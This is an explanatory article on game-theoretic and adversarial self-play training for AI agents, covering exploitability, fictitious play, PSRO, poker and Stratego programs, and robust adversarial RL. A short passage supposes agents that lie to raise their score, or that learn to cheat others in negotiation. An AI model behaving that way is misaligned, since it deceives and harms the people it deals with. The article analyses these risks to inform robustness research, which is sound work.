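# Game-theoretic training and adversarial self-play: do they make AI agents more robust or more dangerous?

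## What is game-theoretic training, and what would count as robust or dangerous?

Game-theoretic training is a family of methods in which an AI agent learns by competing against an opponent that can change along with it. The opponent may be a copy of the agent, a pool of rivals, or an attacker that developers built to make the agent fail. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, trained a checkers program this way in the 1950s. Developers have since applied the idea to poker, network security, military simulation and the safety training of language models. The agent improves through reinforcement learning, and game theory defines what it means to play well when an opponent is also trying to win.

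### Agents, rewards and games

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over the long run. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) described the difficulty of learning when the reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence, since the learner has to divide credit and blame among all the moves that led there.

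A second learner makes this harder, because neither learner faces a fixed environment. A policy that earned a high reward last week may earn a low one today, even though the rules haven't changed. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a central difficulty of training several agents at once, and uses terms from game theory to describe it.

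In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. "Strategy" is the game theorist's word for a policy. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent, so it depends on the opponent. For example, the best response to a timid poker player may lose money against a bold one.

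Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Most dealings between people, firms or states are general-sum, meaning both sides can gain or both can lose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, each serves 2 years. If both confess, each serves 7. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Whatever the other suspect does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year (1 against 2, or 7 against 8), so both confess and serve a total of 14 years, instead of the 4 they would have served if both had lied.

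That unhappy outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, as long as the players can randomise. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for any of the players, as the suspects' case shows.

In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium gives a player something more. There a player can reason by minimax: assume that the opponent will find the most damaging reply to any strategy, and choose the strategy whose worst case is least bad. Write A for the table of payoffs to player one, x for the probabilities with which player one picks among the rows, and y for the probabilities with which player two picks among the columns. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then gives

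max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

The number v is the value of the game. Player one can secure an average payoff of at least v against any opponent, and player two can keep player one's average payoff from exceeding v. An equilibrium strategy provides this guarantee. With three players or general-sum payoffs, this guarantee no longer holds, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can do badly when another player deviates.

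### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is a minimax measure of how much a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent best able to beat it. For two-player zero-sum games, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Both players are in the same position, so the value of the game is 0. If one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, we can test that strategy against each opponent who always plays the same move.

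| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 (against scissors) | 0.25 (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 (against rock) | 0.25 (against scissors) | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 (against paper) | 0.50 (against rock) | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes these replies gets a weighted average of the numbers in the last column, so no opponent can do better than always playing paper. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 a round. A player who chooses each action a third of the time wins a third of the rounds and loses a third against any reply, so their exploitability is zero.

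The uniform player has this safety but wins nothing on average from anyone, including the rock-heavy player, from whom constant paper would take 0.25 a round. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) considers an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If this habit lasts, constant scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round. But constant scissors has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because an opponent who notices and switches to rock wins every round. Counting an opponent's choices can also mislead, because someone who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order has a uniform tally but is completely predictable.

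The same tension appears in larger games, though how severe it is depends a good deal on the method used to exploit the opponent. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) deals with opponents who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. Its experiments compared several methods of exploiting those mistakes and measured how each would fare against a perfectly rational opponent. In the zero-sum games, one method was highly exploitable and another much less so.

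Published exploitability figures need to be read with care. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) scores a whole set of strategies by averaging how much each player would gain from switching to a best response. Two rock-heavy players facing each other score 0.25, but a rock-heavy player facing a uniform one scores 0.125, because only the uniform player can gain by switching. The score is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so two suspects who both confess in the prisoner's dilemma score zero even though both would do better by staying silent.

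That work computed best responses exactly, using linear programming, which is feasible only for small games and not for Go. For larger games, researchers instead train an attacker against the finished agent and report how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. A win demonstrates a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence of robustness because a better attacker may still succeed.

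### Self-play, from checkers to chess

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or an earlier version of itself, so developers don't have to find a separate opponent.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. In one learning procedure, the program played against a copy of itself. The learner adjusted its weights after every move, while its opponent kept the same weights for the whole game. If the learner won, the procedure copied its weights to the opponent. If it failed to win, the procedure made an arbitrary change to the learner's weights and tried again. After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program played better checkers than Samuel did.

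That was a modest standard. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that the program still could not outplay the best humans. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, and the program managed a draw only in one hurried game across the board. Two copies of a program that misjudge positions in the same way will not correct each other. Samuel had also seen long self-play sessions make the program worse, possibly because nothing in the procedure tied its scores for positions to actual wins.

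TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, learned from the final result of each game. A neural network estimated the expected outcome of a position, and the program played both sides, choosing the legal move that the network scored highest. After each move, the algorithm shifted its earlier estimates towards the newer one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. In the simplest version of this rule, suppose the network gives a player a 50% chance of winning before a move and 60% after it. If the algorithm closes a tenth of the gap, the earlier estimate rises to 51%. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the first moves.

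The network started from random weights and played badly at first. Tesauro reports that its early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in backgammon knowledge played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. Version 2.1, which added those features and a short look-ahead search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

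AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, evaluated about 70 million. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

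Developers like self-play because it supplies an opponent that is always available and always about as good as the learner. The even match matters because a player learns little from results that never vary, as when a beginner plays only grandmasters or a grandmaster plays only beginners. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay close. Each game also provides experience from both sides of the board.

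Self-play can still require a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's practice games. A copy of the system may also be the wrong opponent to train against. When IBM built Watson, the system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, its engineers decided against self-play for the betting decisions. Watson was so unlike any human contestant that games against itself would have led to situations that seldom arise in games against people. The engineers instead built statistical models of human contestants from records of nearly 300,000 clues and trained against those.

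Self-play can also fail by going in circles, as rock-paper-scissors shows. A learner that always switches to the best response to its previous self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the learner makes no overall progress. Later training methods deal with such cycles by keeping a varied pool of opponents or averaging over past play.

### What people mean by a strong agent

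People who call an agent strong often mean that it beats the opponents it usually meets. Matches and league tables measure this kind of strength, and their results depend on the test as well as the agent. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position, but lost 24 of 1,200 when DeepMind started the games from the twelve most popular human openings. Critics complained that the original match had handicapped Stockfish by giving it too little memory and a fixed minute per move. The complaint was fair, but AlphaZero still proved stronger when DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match under conditions close to those of a computer chess championship. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

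A high average score does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. Imagine a league in which nearly everybody plays the rock-heavy strategy. A player who always chooses paper finishes first with an average of 0.25 a round, while the uniform player averages zero and finishes in the middle. But always choosing paper is as exploitable as a strategy can be, because a newcomer who plays scissors will beat it every time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives the same warning about games with hidden information, where tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have merely found those opponents' quirks. In security, robustness should mean a low worst-case loss, because a real attacker looks for the one line of play that works. Attackers have found such lines even against Go programs that no human professional can match.

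An agent could score perfectly on both counts and still behave badly outside the game. This hardly matters in chess, where the reward covers everything at stake. In a negotiation, a computer network or a military crisis, the reward is a designer's attempt to write down what matters, and whatever the designer leaves out has no effect on training. An agent that learned to bargain by maximising its own share may be very hard to cheat and still readily cheat others. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, neither suspect can do better than confessing, yet when both confess they serve ten more years between them than if both had stayed silent. Detecting such behaviour requires separate tests of how the agent affects people and interests that its score ignored.

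### What people mean by a dangerous agent

"Dangerous" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to harmful ability, meaning the agent could do serious damage if it tried or if somebody directed it to. It can also refer to a tendency to do harm, meaning the agent does damage unasked when a harmless option was available.

An agent can have the ability to do harm without the tendency to do it, or the reverse. A program that breaks into computer networks only when told to has the ability but not the tendency, so its danger depends mostly on who controls it. A weak chatbot that lies whenever lying raises its score has the tendency but can do little with it. Evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. A tester measures ability by telling the agent to attack and helping it do its best. The tester measures tendency by giving the agent an ordinary task that it can complete by harmful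 or harmless means, then watching which it chooses. An experiment whose rules permit only attacks can measure how well an agent attacks, but it can't reveal much about whether the agent is inclined to.

In adversarial training, an agent trains on the moves or inputs of an attacker that tries to make it fail. This can make the agent more robust while also creating a dangerous one, because training a good defender requires a good attacker, and the developer still has that attacker after training. Even if the defender is entirely well behaved, the attacker could be used as a weapon.

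There are two competing claims about game-theoretic training. The first is that it makes agents more robust, because an opponent that searches for weaknesses finds them during training, when they are easier to fix. The finished system then beats simpler algorithms and resists attackers that would have defeated it before. The second claim is that it makes agents more dangerous. On this view, rewarding an agent for beating an opponent teaches it to bluff, strike first and escalate under pressure, and it will behave the same way outside the game.

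The same training run could make an agent both more robust and more dangerous, but the two claims need different evidence. A higher win rate against the opponents used in training is weak evidence of robustness. Losing less to new attackers who studied the finished agent and had time to adapt to it is much stronger evidence. Showing that training made the agent more dangerous requires comparing it with a similar agent trained without an opponent, on tasks where a peaceful or honest approach could also score well. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the agent was aggressive only because the game could not be won any other way.

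## How are agents trained to anticipate and counter opponents?

Training an agent against opponents requires deciding how to improve it and which opponents it should play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes these decisions as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy by reinforcement learning against a pool of opponents. The outer loop decides which opponents belong in the pool and how often the agent meets each one. In plain self-play, the pool holds only the current policy, so there are no opponents to choose between. Researchers have built much more elaborate outer loops, mainly to stop agents from cycling through the same strategies.

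### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Self-play works well if a policy that beats its predecessor is also stronger against all other opponents. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the difference between two agents' ratings determines how they do against each other, and cyclic when each agent's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other.

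Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic, so self-play moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy beats the last but loses every game to its successor, so exploitability stays at 1, the maximum, however long training runs. A developer who tracked only each new policy's win rate against the last would see 100% every time and miss this weakness.

Taking smaller steps does not fix this. Policy-gradient methods make small changes to the probability of each action, so they can at least represent a random mixture of moves. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play.

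Self-play is more reliable in chess and Go because both players see the whole board and neither needs to randomise. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such zero-sum games, but can oscillate in poker or in general-sum games. Even in Go, the proof gives limited assurance about a neural network, which learns only an approximate strategy and may have learned very little about positions that seldom arise in its own games.

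### Fictitious play: answer the average

George Brown proposed a remedy around 1950. In fictitious play, each player answers the average of everything the opponent has played so far, instead of the opponent's latest policy. After k rounds, each player updates its average like this:

new average = k/(k+1) × old average + 1/(k+1) × best response

The table compares the two methods in rock-paper-scissors. Both fictitious players start with rock and follow the same rule, and when two replies are equally good, they switch to the newer one.

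| Round | Plain self-play | Its exploitability | Fictitious play | Tally of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
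| 7 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Paper | 1 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

Under fictitious play, the individual moves keep cycling and only their average settles, so a developer has to deploy the average. One way is to pick a past policy at random before each game and use it until the game ends. Deploying the newest policy instead would bring exploitability back to 1.

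Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her theorem does not guarantee that this happens quickly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, but this turned out to be false. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t^(1/k). They checked the construction in the proof language Lean. For k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games are contrived, so they don't show how quickly fictitious play usually converges.

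Fictitious play can fail to converge outside zero-sum games. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) traces the first example to Lloyd Shapley, who described a game with three actions per player in 1964.

In large games such as StarCraft or car racing, nobody can compute an exact best response to an opponent's average strategy, so developers train a network to approximate it and often train a second network to imitate the average strategy. In *DiffFP*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) rely on a relaxed version of fictitious play theory that allows approximate best responses, but only if the errors shrink to zero as training continues. Training on a fixed budget does not guarantee this. They also observe that ordinary reinforcement learning policies tend to overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones, which is roughly the problem fictitious play was meant to fix.

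### Double oracle and PSRO: solve the pool

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including the bad ones from the start of training. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, picks the weights by solving a small game. It repeats four steps:

1. Work out the payoff for every pairing of the policies in the two players' pools.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that small game, which gives each player a mixture of policies from its own pool.
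3. For each player, find a best response to the other's mixture, searching all policies in the full game.
4. Add these best responses to the pools, and stop when neither player can gain from one.

Starting from rock, double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds.

| Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
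| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No reply gains anything | 0 |

Rock has to stay in the pool even though it looks useless in the second round, when paper beats it and it beats nothing in the pool. Once scissors arrives, rock is the only agent that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

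In the last column, exploitability does not fall until the final round, so a developer who stops early may end up with a policy as weak as the first one. With fictitious play, it is already down to 1/3 after three rounds, though it never reaches zero in this run.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle is certain to reach an equilibrium, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy and the number of policies is finite. But it can take a very large number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the bigger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the pool is 7, the best response is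 8, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. Players can spell out their numbers in binary, one digit per move, so a game of 20 moves has over a million numbers. Zhang and Sandholm add that double oracle usually converges fast in practice, often within tens or hundreds of rounds.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the deep-learning form of double oracle. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact best response with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the exact payoffs with averages over simulated games. They also let the developer choose how to weight the pool of policies. With all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO reduces to the circular procedure in the first table. Equal weights make it a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights make it double oracle.

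Balduzzi and colleagues tested several of these weightings on Colonel Blotto, a highly cyclic game in which each side divides a limited force among several battlefields. PSRO with equilibrium weights greatly outperformed plain self-play, and equal weights did about as well as equilibrium weights. Their own variant did better than both by training agents against opponents they could already beat, so that each agent developed a speciality instead of patching its weaknesses. The aim was to produce a strong and varied pool rather than to make each agent robust.

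PSRO loses some of double oracle's certainty. When training fails to find a policy that beats the pool's mixture, the developer can't easily tell whether no such policy exists or the learning algorithm wasn't good enough to find it. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) also identifies the simulations as the part of the method that uses the most computation. With 100 policies per player, a two-player game has 10,000 pairings to evaluate, and a three-player game has a million combinations. Adding a third player also removes the guarantees behind equilibrium weighting, which hold only for two-player zero-sum games, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes.

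### AlphaStar's league: pay some agents to find faults

A pool of past policies contains only the opponents that training happened to produce. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, added agents whose whole job was to find weaknesses. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, describe three kinds of agent in its league:

- Main agents learn to beat the whole league. The matchmaking favours the opponents that give them the most trouble.
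- Main exploiters train only against the latest main agent. Once one has found a winning strategy, it joins the pool, and the next main agent has to learn to beat it.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares, including its past members.

In rock-paper-scissors terms, a main agent that plays rock too often soon faces an exploiter that always plays paper. The exploiter can expose that weakness even though it is a poor player overall, since scissors always beats it. Because the exploiter stays in the pool of opponents, the main agent will lose to it more often if it drifts back to rock later.

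Before league training, AlphaStar learned from about a million replays of human games, which gave it competent play and a variety of opening strategies. According to Bairamian and colleagues, league training then took 44 days and about 3,000 graphics processors, plus a very large number of ordinary processors. Exploiters take longer to find new weaknesses as the main agent improves, which becomes a bottleneck.

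Bairamian and colleagues gave the exploiters access to the main agent's estimates of how well it was doing. An exploiter then earned reward for making a move that left the main agent in a position it rated as poor, without waiting for the game to end. These exploiters learned faster than ordinary ones in several games, including tic-tac-toe and the commercial fighting game *For Honor*. Access to a target's internals evidently helps an attacker, so a developer's own exploiters may find faults sooner than an outsider would.

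League training has no convergence theorem comparable to Robinson's. How well it protects an agent depends on whether the exploiters are skilled and varied enough to find the agent's important faults.

### Regret, and how programs learned poker

Hidden cards make it harder to define a good move in poker. A bluff works only because the player would also bet with a strong hand, and the more often a player bluffs, the less each bluff earns. A poker agent therefore has to choose how to play its hand based partly on how it would have played the other hands it could hold.

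Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, is based on regret, a measure of how much better a player would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the player's regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, the player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. In the next round, that means playing paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

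Low regret leads to equilibrium by a short argument. Let u be player one's average payoff over many rounds, and suppose that each player's average regret is at most ε. Then:

- No strategy earns player one more than u + ε against player two's average strategy, or player one's regret would exceed ε. The value of the game is therefore at most u + ε.
- Player one's average strategy earns at least u − ε against any reply, or player two's regret would exceed ε.

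Player one's average strategy therefore has a worst-case payoff within 2ε of the game's value, so its exploitability is at most 2ε. As regret shrinks towards zero, exploitability does too. The second step relies on player two's gain being player one's loss, so the argument does not extend to general-sum games.

Poker has too many complete strategies to keep a regret for each, so CFR keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can recognise, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. It weights each regret by how likely the deal and the opponent's play are to lead to that situation, assuming the player was trying to reach it. This "counterfactual" weighting ensures that reducing regret in every situation reduces it for the whole game.

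*Pipeline PSRO* (2020) credits CFR with beating top humans at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using a simplified version of the game. Such simplifications typically treat similar hands or bets as identical. CFR's convergence guarantee then applies to the simplified game, and to the real game only as far as the two are similar.

CFR is hard to combine with neural networks. As with fictitious play, only the average of all its strategies converges, so a single network holding the current strategy is not enough, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) observes. When CFR learns from sampled games, it must also magnify the results of rare lines of play. Rudolph and colleagues explain that this makes the training signal very noisy, especially in long games.

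With three players, low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Even if every player learned an equilibrium strategy, the strategies might belong to different equilibria. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if each has learned a different convention. Programs can still play well without this guarantee. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported one that was superhuman at multiplayer poker.

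### DeepNash: change the learning itself

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10^33, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The poker methods that reason over every hand an opponent might hold can't handle that many arrangements.

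DeepMind's DeepNash went back to self-play and changed the way it learned. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that training against past versions, with hand-made rewards or expert data, lacks a theoretical foundation and is hard to tune. Their alternative, regularised Nash dynamics, has three steps:

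1. Choose a reference policy for each player and change the rewards. A player pays a penalty for taking an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains when the opponent does so.
2. Let both players learn in this modified game until they settle.
3. Make the policies they settled on the new reference policies, and start again.

If π is a player's probability of taking the action it took, and π_ref is the reference policy's probability of taking it, the modified reward is

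reward − η log(π / π_ref) + η log(π′ / π′_ref)

where π′ and π′_ref are the same quantities for the opponent and η sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, a large family of learning rules produces strategies that keep returning close to where they started, a behaviour known as Poincaré recurrence. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) showed that modifying the reward makes such learning converge, though to a slightly shifted equilibrium. Updating the reference policy removes the shift over time.

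Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. The example starts from reference policies that choose heads 99.9% of the time, with η set to 0.2. In the first modified game, the players settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads. Their policies are still far from equilibrium but no longer cycle, and the next pass starts from those policies.

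The proof assumes that the players' strategies converge before each update, but DeepNash ran a fixed number of learning steps and accepted an approximate answer. Its network also gave every legal move, including blunders, at least a small probability, so the team added steps to filter out unlikely moves. Nobody could check how close the result came to equilibrium, because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable.

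DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, discount this result because most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, where people knew they were playing DeepNash, it won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

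### Ataraxos, and whether the outer loop matters

DeepNash showed that regularisation could do some of the work of an opponent pool. Samuel Sokota and colleagues took this further in 2023 with magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy to maximise

expected value − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

Here α controls how strongly the rule pulls the policy towards the reference, often uniformly random play, and η controls how far the policy can move in one update. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that ordinary policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning, such as PPO, already contain similar terms. They suspected that researchers had dismissed these methods for hidden-information games because nobody had tuned them properly.

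To test this, they wrote code to compute exact exploitability in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, DeepNash's algorithm and methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR failed to outperform the generic ones. Sokota is also an author of this study and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but computing exact exploitability left little room to choose opponents that favored the generic methods. The games have to be small enough to solve, so the result may not carry over to much larger games like StarCraft.

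Sokota and colleagues then applied the approach to Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, starts self-play with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both during training. If the regularisation fades too fast, the policy improves quickly but loses its randomness and often becomes easy to exploit. If it fades too slowly, the policy stays underdeveloped. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. After self-play, a third learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.

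During a match, Ataraxos searches for a move by sampling many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, playing out each candidate move with its own network on both sides, and shifting its policy towards the moves that did well. The shift has to be small, because otherwise the program learns to exploit quirks of its simulated copy that other opponents do not share. When the team removed the term that kept the policy close to the trained network, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it scored without search.

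In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

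| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | About 5.5 billion | About 163 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Main test against humans | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer |

Sokota and colleagues made both cost estimates. DeepMind told them its code no longer worked, so the two programs have never met.

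The Niemeijer match is a much better test of robustness than a run of games against unsuspecting strangers, because a strong opponent had the time and incentive to look for weaknesses. Still, a human can try only a few ideas in 20 games. A program trained to attack the agent, like those that have beaten superhuman Go programs, could play millions of games to find a weakness.

The same design also set new records in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and in Hanabi, a cooperative game for two to five players. Every player in the Hanabi tests was a copy of the same system, so the scores don't measure how well it would cooperate with a partner who had learned different conventions.

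Straka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about simple training in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player hunts for the other's hidden base. Their agent trained only against its current self and received a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it led the public rankings for ten weeks and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers used human replays, extra rewards and a population of opponents, but reached only the top 25. The newer agent also had a much faster simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the population.

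Cycling is still a real problem despite these successes. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both reward randomness during training, which keeps a policy from switching entirely from rock to paper. The Generals.io team also found that a running average of the network's parameters played better than the latest version. These results suggest that in two-player zero-sum games, a carefully regularised inner loop can often replace a compute-intensive outer loop. They are much weaker evidence about games with other incentives.

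### When the opponent is a disturbance

An agent can train against an opponent even when its task involves no other player. A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in the real world because the floor is slippery or its weight differs slightly from the simulated weight. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), treat such differences as the moves of an adversary. The adversary might push on a simulated robot's feet while the robot, which they call the protagonist, tries to keep walking. The protagonist maximises a reward that the adversary minimises, so the game is zero-sum. Training alternates between them, holding one policy fixed while the other improves.

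At an equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's worst-case performance would be as good as possible across all the disturbances the adversary can apply. The designer chooses those disturbances, so a robot trained against pushes on its feet has no guarantee of coping with a faulty sensor. Because both players are neural networks learning by trial and error, training is also not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

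In practice, the adversary is often too strong, because knocking a robot over is easier than teaching it to walk. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. A protagonist that always falls over learns very little. Researchers have responded by limiting what the adversary can do or penalizing it for the force it uses. *Taming the Adversary* instead scores the damage relative to the size of the disturbance, so the adversary gains more from a well-placed nudge than from brute force.

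A driving experiment suggests that a less hostile adversary can produce a more robust agent. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers trained several driving policies, froze them, and then trained a new adversary against each one to disturb the car's steering and acceleration. The baseline policy had no collisions at first but got rapidly worse as the adversary improved. Policies from Pinto's method earned rewards similar to the baseline's. Another policy was trained with a version of fictitious play in which the adversary's reward was not simply the negative of the car's, and that policy's failure rate stayed at zero under attack.

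## Does this training teach a system to beat weaker algorithms?

Game-theoretic training usually teaches an agent to beat weaker algorithms on average. It doesn't necessarily teach the agent to beat them by as much as possible or to beat every algorithm ranked below it, even if those opponents never learn or adapt. Winning by as much as possible takes a different kind of training, which tends to make the agent easier to beat. Beating every lower-ranked opponent is the least dependable of the three results, because an agent can rank higher overall and still lose to particular lower-ranked opponents.

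### What equilibrium play wins

Most of the methods in the previous section aim at equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move equally often, which only breaks even with the rock-heavy player. Rock, paper and scissors all do equally well against this strategy, so an opponent can't make a mistake.

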